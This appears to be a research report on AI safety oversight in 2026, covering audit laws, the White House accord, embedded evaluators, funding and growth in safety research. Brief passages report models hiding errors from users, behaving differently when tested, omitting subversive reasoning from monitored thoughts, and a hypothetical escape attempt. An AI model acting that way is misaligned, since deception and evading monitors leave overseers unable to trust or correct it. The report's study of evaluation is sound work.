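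Congress could still weaken the Illinois law before its first audit. A House bill published in June would have required audits of four developers every six months but frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new audit requirements on developers. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November. If Congress passes that version, Illinois can probably keep its audits.

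### The accord and the pledges

Promises created demand sooner than laws did. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of oversight:

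- Technical controls, including measures to stop models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives both sets of reports.

The accord names no common auditor or testing method. In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, but CNA reports that they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place. An auditor hired on time may therefore start work before those standards are in place. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both named outside evaluators, but Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not seem to have done so.

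OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised more than the accord calls for. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. He said they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, according to two people familiar with the negotiations, both companies on 5 October still wanted strict control over publication. They feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that the article did not accurately describe all its discussions. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter setting minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

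On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture as evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers, has a narrow task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

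A month later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo's team also has six members, but its terms are tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods, for four months |
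| Talking to staff | As freely as with a colleague, outside those exceptions | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential.

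Critics thought OpenAI had broken its promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, said that Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to retract the promise quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

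Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge. The clearest evidence is Transluce's statement that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI may still keep its promise, since it plans a more complete assessment with Transluce in early 2027. It also has legal reasons to look careful, because California sued it in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of lost control (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

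### Dependence on developers

The most common objection to outside testing is that a tester who offends a developer may lose access. METR and Redwood Research faced this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied more complete transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI also redacted non-public information from their report, and they changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments.

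Both organisations stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Their concern was reasonable, since developers can refuse to cooperate, but it may have made the public report gentler.

Funding is also a problem for some evaluators. METR accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing power from the companies. AVERI does accept donations from these employees, who Brundage says know where the problems are. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is the company's researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but it looks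 more like a service to OpenAI than a check on it.

Evaluators can publish the conditions they worked under, as Transluce and Apollo plan to do, so that readers can discount a report if the developer withheld too much. Laws requiring audits could help more, because developers could no longer threaten to go without one. They could still choose a lenient auditor, so AVERI's work on common standards matters even in states with an audit law.

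### Missed dangers and limited capacity

Tests can also miss a dangerous behaviour because it is rare. Suppose a model tries to escape from its environment once in every 10,000 sessions. A tester who runs 1,000 sessions will see no attempt about 90% of the time:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

A company that runs a million sessions should expect about 100 attempts. More testing helps only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use, and Apollo and OpenAI have shown that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its later versions to hide errors from users.

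Embedded evaluators partly address this problem. Apollo will look at records of how OpenAI's staff used the models, which do not depend on how a model behaves in a staged test. It will also examine whether the models' written reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine their safeguards. Both methods are incomplete, since models may learn to leave such thoughts out of their reasoning.

Testers also struggle to keep up with better models. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at about four minutes for GPT-4. In May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's existing tasks. If a model completes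 nearly every task, the test can give only a minimum for its time horizon.

METR could write longer tasks, but they are expensive. If it wrote 20 tasks of 40 hours each and paid three experts to do every task so that it could time them, the work would take 2,400 hours, well over a year for one person, before anyone tested a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimates that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, they would grow from 16 hours to 40 hours in about five months.

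Placing evaluators inside AI companies draws on the same staff as other testing. METR's six staff at Anthropic equal more than a fifth of the 27 technical staff it lists, and it has also agreed to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring. Anthropic compares its scheme to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because big banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he preferred six evaluators to none.

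### Whether measuring risk reduces it

Finding a dangerous ability in a model doesn't make the model safer, and if the best researchers go into testing, fewer remain to work out how to make models safe. METR responds that decision-makers may not see danger coming, or may see it and fail to coordinate, so the world needs early warnings backed by evidence. Yudkowsky thought there would be no fire alarm for AGI, and METR is in effect trying to build one.

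Testing has led to some changes. METR helped develop the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as their models' measured abilities rise, and many have adopted policies based on it. OpenAI has fixed security flaws that government testers found. But several developers have since weakened the commitments in these policies to pause if tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous threshold. The published terms for embedded evaluators don't seem to let them stop a training run or a release. Transluce can take its concerns to OpenAI's safety committee, which then has to decide what to do.

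## Money for safety and governance work

The organisations that test AI models started on grants from a few donors. In 2023, for example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $882,000 to Apollo Research and $325,000 to ARC Evals, the project that became METR. Since then, people who own shares in AI companies have promised far larger sums, most of which they have not yet paid.

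### Spending by source

Nobody publishes an official total for AI safety spending. The table combines funders' databases and announcements with *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses. Amounts are in millions of dollars. "Pledged" means a funder has announced the money but may pay it over several years.

| Year | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Other foundations and donors | Both together | Government research grants | AI companies and their foundations |
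|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | | 91 | | |
| 2022 | | | 119 | | |
| 2023 | 46 | 34 | 80 | 10 | 20 pledged |
| 2024 | 28 (technical research only) | under 30 (Longview only) | | 10 | about 2 |
| 2025 | 400 | 141 | 541 | 11 pledged | |
| 2026 | 1,000 expected | 530 expected | 1,530 expected | 34 pledged, including 7.5 from OpenAI | 250 expected |

The government column excludes the AI safety institutes' running budgets. Its 2023 and 2024 entries are a $20 million programme at America's National Science Foundation, and Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of that money. The 2026 entry is the Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI gave it $7.5 million in February and said the money would not influence which projects were chosen, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

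Foundation money fell by about a third in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, mainly because the FTX Future Fund had closed when its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund had given AI safety about $32 million between February and August of that year. Some grantees had to return money.

The large rise came in 2025. Metaculus forecasters had expected Open Philanthropy to spend $78 million on AI risk that year, about a fifth of the bulletin's figure, though they had slightly overestimated the number of safety papers. But the jump from $46 million to $400 million overstates the change, because the 2023 figure counts grants aimed at the risks of advanced AI, while the 2025 figure counts all the public grants of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

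The yearly figures also depend on when a funder records a grant. Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million over five years, and all of it counts towards 2021. The estimate for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is less certain. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and the bulletin's $350 million for 2026 is roughly double the increase over that half-year. The SFF figure includes some work on other subjects. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the fund's 89 grantees and found that about 86% of its $34 million, or roughly $29 million, went to AI.

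A large gift can also go unspent. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than five times what the main funders granted in 2022. The table leaves it out because counting it in 2021 would make 2022 to 2025 look like a steep decline.

Governments have become the field's main source of money only if we count their announcements in full. Some people think they have, and *A genealogy of AI safety* dates the change to around 2023. In April of that year, Britain promised its taskforce £100 million, more than the $80 million that foundations gave in 2023. But the taskforce had one full-time researcher in June, so it can't have spent much of the money by December. By 2025 the foundations were giving several times the combined annual budgets of the British and American institutes. Including the European AI Office would narrow the gap, though much of its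 work has little to do with safety in the narrow sense.

Most of the 2025 money came from donors who were interested in AI safety before ChatGPT. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient's main backers, were giving to the field by 2019, as was Tallinn. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is more mainstream and gave $10 million. Some new funds also rely on established donors. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, got its first funding from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker that grew out of effective altruism.

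### Who pays for the papers

Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference tracker, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, 10 the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute. If no paper credits more than one of them, 138 papers credit at least one of the three funders, and 87% of those credit Open Philanthropy.

The 120 papers that rely on safety philanthropy depend heavily on one funder, Open Philanthropy, but they are only about 5% of the total. Roughly three-quarters of all the papers have no visible link to any funder, training programme or organisation on the tracker's list. Most conference research on safety would probably have gone ahead even if Open Philanthropy had closed.

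Open Philanthropy's indirect influence is larger than 5%, though nobody has measured by how much. It has supported MATS, which led 48 papers according to the tracker, and a former MATS fellow who now works at a university may have no reason to acknowledge that support.

The money behind the other papers is hard to trace because nobody labels it as safety money. A doctoral student on an ordinary computer-science stipend can write a paper on jailbreaks without any safety grant. If each of the 804 papers from 2026 without a listed backer cost $100,000 in salaries and computing, the total would be about $80 million, as much as the main foundations gave in 2023, and none of it would appear in the table. The $100,000 is invented, but any plausible figure gives a large sum. Mainstream institutions are therefore paying for much more safety research than one would estimate from dedicated grants alone.

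Dedicated organisations are much more exposed. Coefficient supplied about 74% of the foundation money in the 2025 row. When Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on digital sentience, the affected groups had to turn to much smaller funders. With the OpenAI Foundation included, Coefficient's share would fall to about 56% in the bulletin's 2026 figures, but only if the other funders give as much as forecast.

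Dependence on one funder also shapes what people study. According to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, Open Philanthropy recorded $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024, of which 68% (about $19 million) went to evaluations and benchmarks. This helps explain why testing organisations grew faster than those working on theory.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is the largest new donor that has started paying out money. It held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", but WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) noted that the foundation gave no time frame.

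The OpenAI Foundation's spending began slowly. In 2024 the non-profit gave away $7.6 million, including $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Both grants came after companies had announced two safety funds of $10 million each in late 2023, which make up the $20 million in the table. In 2025 the non-profit made grants of about $41 million, nearly all to community organisations, and the bulletin lists none for AI safety.

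In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised at least $1 billion for the year. By early December it had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Only part of the money is for safety. The foundation also pays for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local non-profits, including arts groups and newsrooms. The AI resilience programme covers model safety, but also young people's use of AI and preparation for natural epidemics. The bulletin's figure of $250 million for safety is a guess based on $130 million of grants announced by the middle of the year.

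Even that would make it one of the field's three largest funders, with very few people to choose the grants. The bulletin lists two staff for the foundation's AI safety work and 70 for Coefficient's. Each of the foundation's two staff would have to grant about $125 million in 2026, compared with $14 million per person at Coefficient. The foundation has been hiring, so the gap may have narrowed, but it gives some support to doubts that the field can spend a sudden windfall well.

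### Money from Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, valued the pledges at $112 billion at the price of the November share sale. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches employees' gifts of equity. But the company's prospectus describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, with uncertain timing and recipients, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

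So almost none of this money counts as spending yet, though a small part of it could transform the field. If the founders gave away 5% of the pledged amount each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive

$112 billion × 0.05 × 0.1 = $560 million a year

which is slightly more than the foundations in the table gave in 2025. Both percentages are invented, and the true share for safety could be far lower. Dario Amodei explained his pledge by the danger of concentrated wealth, and the US Treasury Secretary has said that at least one founder will give to a savings programme for American children.

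There are better reasons to expect safety donations from Anthropic's staff. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions* found that nearly 30 of them had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.) Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist and a director at SecureBio, argued that a dollar is worth more to a charity now if a great deal of money will reach it next year. This applies Cotton-Barratt's argument about early work to donations, and it has the same weakness, because donors who hurry may fund worse projects.

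METR rules out this money because it bans donations from developers' staff. A researcher who criticises Anthropic while funded by one of its founders may be honest, but readers would have reason to wonder whether they are. Money from older donors doesn't fully avoid this problem. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, although he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

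### Capabilities spending against safety spending

People often say that the world spends thousands of times more on making AI capable than on making it safe. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page from the EA Crux Project, puts the ratio at 10,000 to 1 and attributes it to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The page also compares more than $100 billion in company spending on building AGI with about $10 million in public-sector safety research, and dividing these round figures gives the same ratio.

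That denominator leaves out foundations and companies. The same page estimates worldwide safety research at $250 million to $400 million a year, which would reduce the ratio to between 250 and 400. Even this estimate appears to leave out the companies' own safety teams, whose cost the page lists as unknown. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at four developers. By a common rule of thumb, an employee's full cost is about twice their salary, or around $600,000 for a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2023. That gives a rough estimate of $220 million a year for the four developers' safety staff, before counting most of the computing power they use.

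The numerator has the opposite problem, because the largest figures are for data centres, which companies also use to run search engines, advertising and other firms' software, and to answer chatbot users' questions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta own about another third of it, but their AI labs get much less.

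Anthropic's accounts allow a closer look at one developer. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing, of which serving customers took $2.38 billion and training, research and internal use at least $5.93 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The prospectus does not give the cost of safety research. But Anthropic has said that safety took 6% of its computing for AI research and development in a sample week in July, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported. That makes the ratio at Anthropic

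94 / 6 ≈ 16 to 1

That share is less than a third of the 20% that OpenAI once promised its safety researchers. Anthropic chose both the week and the definition of safety. If only a tenth of the safety computing went to the problems that people with a narrow definition care about, the ratio would be nearly 160 to 1.

If the 6% held for all of the $5.93 billion, Anthropic would have spent about $360 million on safety computing alone in six months, two-thirds of what the foundations gave in all of 2025. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the $5.93 billion pays for staff using Claude in their ordinary work, but it is still large enough to make any ratio based on grants alone misleading.

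We can't measure the ratio of AI spending to safety spending for the whole industry, because the other developers don't seem to publish comparable figures. We can only estimate how high it might be. Suppose that five other developers each spend as much as Anthropic on training, research and internal use. The six would spend about $71 billion a year, or 130 times the foundation grants of 2025. If all six also devoted 6% of that to safety, the ratio would fall to about 14 to 1. The 6% assumption is generous, since Anthropic has more reason than most to spend on safety, and both estimates leave out salaries. The ratio would reach the thousands only if we defined safety much more narrowly or counted spending on most of the world's data centres.

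## Whether growth after 2022 broke with the earlier trend

Papers, staff, government institutes and grants have all grown since 2022, but the field was already growing when ChatGPT appeared. A surge prediction has two parts, that growth would speed up and that AI's new prominence would be the cause. The first can be tested by extending the growth rate from before ChatGPT and comparing the result with what happened. The second is harder to test, because researchers gained better models to study and companies gained products to protect at about the same time as AI became more prominent.

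### Papers

The tracker that covers three machine-learning conferences counted 26 safety papers in 2020 and 48 in 2022, which is yearly growth of

(48/26)^(1/2) − 1 ≈ 36%

Three more years at that rate would have produced

48 × 1.36³ ≈ 120

safety papers in 2025. The conferences accepted 744.

Projecting safety's share of accepted papers accounts for the growth of the conferences. If the share had stayed at its 2022 level of 0.96%, 2025 would have had 118 safety papers, almost the same as in the first projection. If the share had kept rising by 16% a year, as it did from 2020 to 2022, there would have been 186. This last projection is the fairest of the three because it allows for both larger conferences and the earlier rise in safety's share.

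| Safety papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the number had kept growing by 36% a year | 65 | 89 | 120 |
| If the share had stayed at its 2022 level | 64 | 86 | 118 |
| If the share had kept growing by 16% a year | 74 | 116 | 186 |
| Observed | 101 | 370 | 744 |

The earlier trend rests on very few papers. If chance had produced six fewer papers in 2020 and seven more in 2022, as it easily could have, the projection for 2025 would rise to about 250. Starting the trend from 2019, which had nine papers, gives much the same figure. The observed number, 744, is three times as high, and it would still be well above 250 if half of those papers were old work under a new name.

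Silva's count of ten conferences shows a similar break. It includes 34 safety papers from 2020, 126 from 2021 and 2022 combined, and 1,282 from 2025. If growth was steady from 2020 to 2022, it was about 49% a year. At that rate there would have been about 250 papers in 2025, a fifth of the actual number. The share of ethics papers in the same data hardly changed overall, and at the machine-learning and language conferences it fell to 4.2% by 2025. The break was therefore specific to safety, because bigger conferences or a general rise in concern about AI's harms should have lifted ethics as well.

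The break is much smaller when safety is defined broadly. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the tracker's three conferences and the main language-processing conferences for safety keywords. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. Had the share stayed at 9%, there would have been about 1,600 in 2025. Georgetown's worldwide count, also broad, grew by about 33% a year both from 2017 to 2022 and from 2018 to 2023, so including 2023 did not noticeably raise the rate.

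Outside the conferences, alignment research was already growing fast by 2022. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) counted articles on arXiv and the Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers post their work. The number rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, or by at least 80% a year. Some of that growth came from the forum opening in 2018. Some of the conference papers could have come from people who would previously have written forum posts. But these people can't account for most of the rise in conference papers, since only about one safety paper in six in 2026 had a visible link to a safety organisation or funder.

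### Staff

The number of technical staff at dedicated organisations did not break with its earlier trend. In McAleese's 2022 model it grew by 28% a year, and his two headcounts imply growth of at most 26% a year since then. The organisations' founding dates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* suggest that growth accelerated before ChatGPT.

| Founded in | Technical organisations | Non-technical organisations |
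|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | 3 | 6 |
| 2019–2020 | 3 | 5 |
| 2021–2022 | 23 | 6 |
| 2023–2024 | 25 | 18 |

ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022, so it could have prompted almost none of the 23 technical organisations in the third row. These organisations, which include Anthropic, Redwood Research and MATS, appeared while foundations were increasing their spending. The technical groups founded in 2021 and 2022 had 227 staff in 2025, and those founded in 2023 and 2024 had 219. The list probably misses some groups that opened and closed early, and so undercounts those founded before 2021.

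The growth of non-technical organisations did speed up after ChatGPT. Eighteen opened in 2023 and 2024, including the British and American AI safety institutes and the European AI Office. Even without those three, the number more than doubled. Advocacy changed most, with six of the nine advocacy groups on the list dating from 2023 or later, including PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI in its new role.

McAleese also noticed this acceleration. The straight line he fitted to the non-technical totals partly hides it, because he counted each organisation at its 2025 staff size from the day it opened.

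Research on AI governance had also sped up once before. Juric and colleagues found hardly any papers on AI policy until 2018 and strong growth in the next two years. The number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, but researchers choose their own tags, and without a figure from before 2022 we can't tell whether this rise broke with the earlier trend.

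These staff counts mostly leave out academics, whose papers account for most of the break from the earlier trend at the conferences. In March 2024, replying to the forum question *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese said he suspected that safety work in academia had grown faster than staff at new organisations linked to effective altruism. The tracker's later figures support this.

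### What could explain the break in papers

The number of safety papers grew fastest in 2024, when it multiplied by 3.7. Because research takes time to publish, a doctoral student who switched to safety a few months after ChatGPT's release would typically have published that year. This timing fits the idea that public attention drew people in, but it fits two other explanations equally well. By then, researchers could run experiments on capable chatbots, and companies had a commercial reason to make those chatbots behave well.

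**Language models became easy to study.** Chalkidis and Søgaard found that generative AI rose from about 15% of conference papers in 2022 to about 50% in 2025. Suppose that safety papers had simply kept pace with generative AI. The tracker's 48 papers would have multiplied by 2.45 because the conferences grew, and by another 3.3 because generative AI took a larger share of them:

48 × 2.45 × 3.3 ≈ 390

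That is about half of the 744 papers in 2025. The estimate is rough because the two counts cover slightly different conferences and because some researchers surely took up language models to study their safety.

Safety researchers also gained more datasets to work with. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Nine were from before 2021, 16 from 2021 and 17 from 2022, so the other 102 must have appeared after 2022. Each dataset makes later papers quicker to produce, since a student can download it and test a new model in days. Silva found that over the same period safety research moved from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models, which such datasets make easier.

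McAleese predicted something like this before ChatGPT. He expected AI systems to become more like the first AGI, which would let researchers experiment on realistic examples and make the subject more tractable. Technical progress probably helped drive an earlier rise too. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that safety publications grew from 2016, and they assumed that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason.

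Growing public worry about AI could explain why more people entered the field, but it does not explain what they chose to study. Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for papers on two dangers that the press had covered heavily, the loss of skills from relying on AI and addiction to it. Among about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, only ten dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health. Across all the years they examined, they found two papers on addiction and none on the loss of skills. A keyword search will miss some papers, but probably not hundreds.

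Attention may have encouraged safety work less directly, by changing what researchers believed. A survey cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's release significantly affected how respondents viewed progress towards human-level AI. Researchers who now expect such AI within their careers have a reason to study its safety even if they ignore the news.

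**Companies needed the research.** Chalkidis and Søgaard, like Delaney and colleagues, think companies study what helps them comply with the law and please customers. They also think companies prefer risks that are easy to measure, and that academics follow the companies' lead, partly because companies have the money, the computing power and much of the talent. They say this account relies heavily on their own perception. It fits the popularity of alignment training, but only a fifth of the tracker's safety papers are on that subject. Companies may still shape the rest by deciding which models academics can examine, but nobody has measured how much.

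By 2022 AI safety already had established research problems, a forum full of ideas and programmes to train newcomers. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher looking back on 12 years of arguments about AI risk wrote that the field had already brought safety into mainstream AI, but in a "sanitized" version that left out existential risk. Talk of extinction remained close to taboo even in the 2020s. If this is right, early workers made it respectable to publish on safety, and a later shock could then bring in many people at once.

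Earlier field-building alone would probably have produced a smoother rise in papers. Funding does not explain the timing well either, because foundation spending fell by about a third in 2023, just before the biggest jump in papers. The evidence best supports easier experiments as the largest single cause of the rise, helped by earlier field-building that had made the subject ready for newcomers. Public attention better explains the new governance and advocacy groups, which need no models to experiment on and whose numbers rose as soon as politicians took an interest.

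### What newcomers say about their reasons

Surveys could settle much of this, but nobody seems to have asked people who entered the field after 2022 why they came. *How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on interviews with an earlier generation. All of them knew of effective altruism or the rationalist community, a related movement concerned with clear reasoning, and most were active in at least one. Three said Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had strongly influenced their decision to work on safety, and three credited articles by 80,000 Hours.

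In March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about risk. Machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical arguments. This gives some support to the view that a published experiment on a chatbot would recruit more mainstream researchers than a warning about extinction would. However, Gates asked what the interviewees liked to read, and nobody checked what they later worked on.

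In one well-documented case, attention drew in someone from outside research. John Sherman, a television and video producer in Baltimore, told Transformer in *The AI safety movement needs normies* that he knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME. He now runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement but parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words.

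A useful survey would cover when first-time safety authors began their projects, what they would otherwise have studied, and whether a model, an adviser, a grant or the news first led them to the subject. It should also include people who moved into other popular subjects in the same years, because nearly all the safety authors might mention ChatGPT, even those who changed subject for ordinary career reasons.

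### Whether the attention lasts

AI safety work kept growing after the American government turned away from safety in 2025, when it renamed its AI safety institute and complained about regulation. Foundations gave far more that year than in 2024, and safety's share of conference papers rose from 6.1% in 2025 to 8.3% in 2026, so researchers apparently did not need the government's encouragement. If a burst of publicity had caused the rise, growth should have slowed as interest faded or politicians turned to other things. The share's relative growth has slowed since 2024, but one would expect that once a subject is no longer tiny.

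The public still worries about AI, but mostly about dangers other than existential risk. Transformer cited an NBC News poll from around early 2026 in which American voters viewed AI even less favourably than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In a 2025 poll, existential risk ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants to start from jobs, surveillance and children, because those concerns draw large crowds. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement built on them will drop existential risk when it has to choose. If Leicht is right, lasting attention to AI could produce a lot of new policy work but very little of the kind early safety workers wanted.

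The incidents of summer 2026 led to promises within weeks, including embedded evaluators and the White House accord. Other signs of a second surge are weak. The American testing centre had not received a large budget increase by the end of the year. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, before the incidents, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and the one in November drew more than 100. Two protests in one city are poor evidence, but they do not suggest that the incidents drew many new protesters.

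Conference papers cannot yet show any effect, because researchers submitted the 2026 papers before the incidents became public. Safety's share of papers has been rising by about two percentage points a year, so on that trend it would reach a little over 10% in 2027. A share well above that would suggest the incidents drew in more researchers, though a new model or dataset that made experiments easier could have the same effect.
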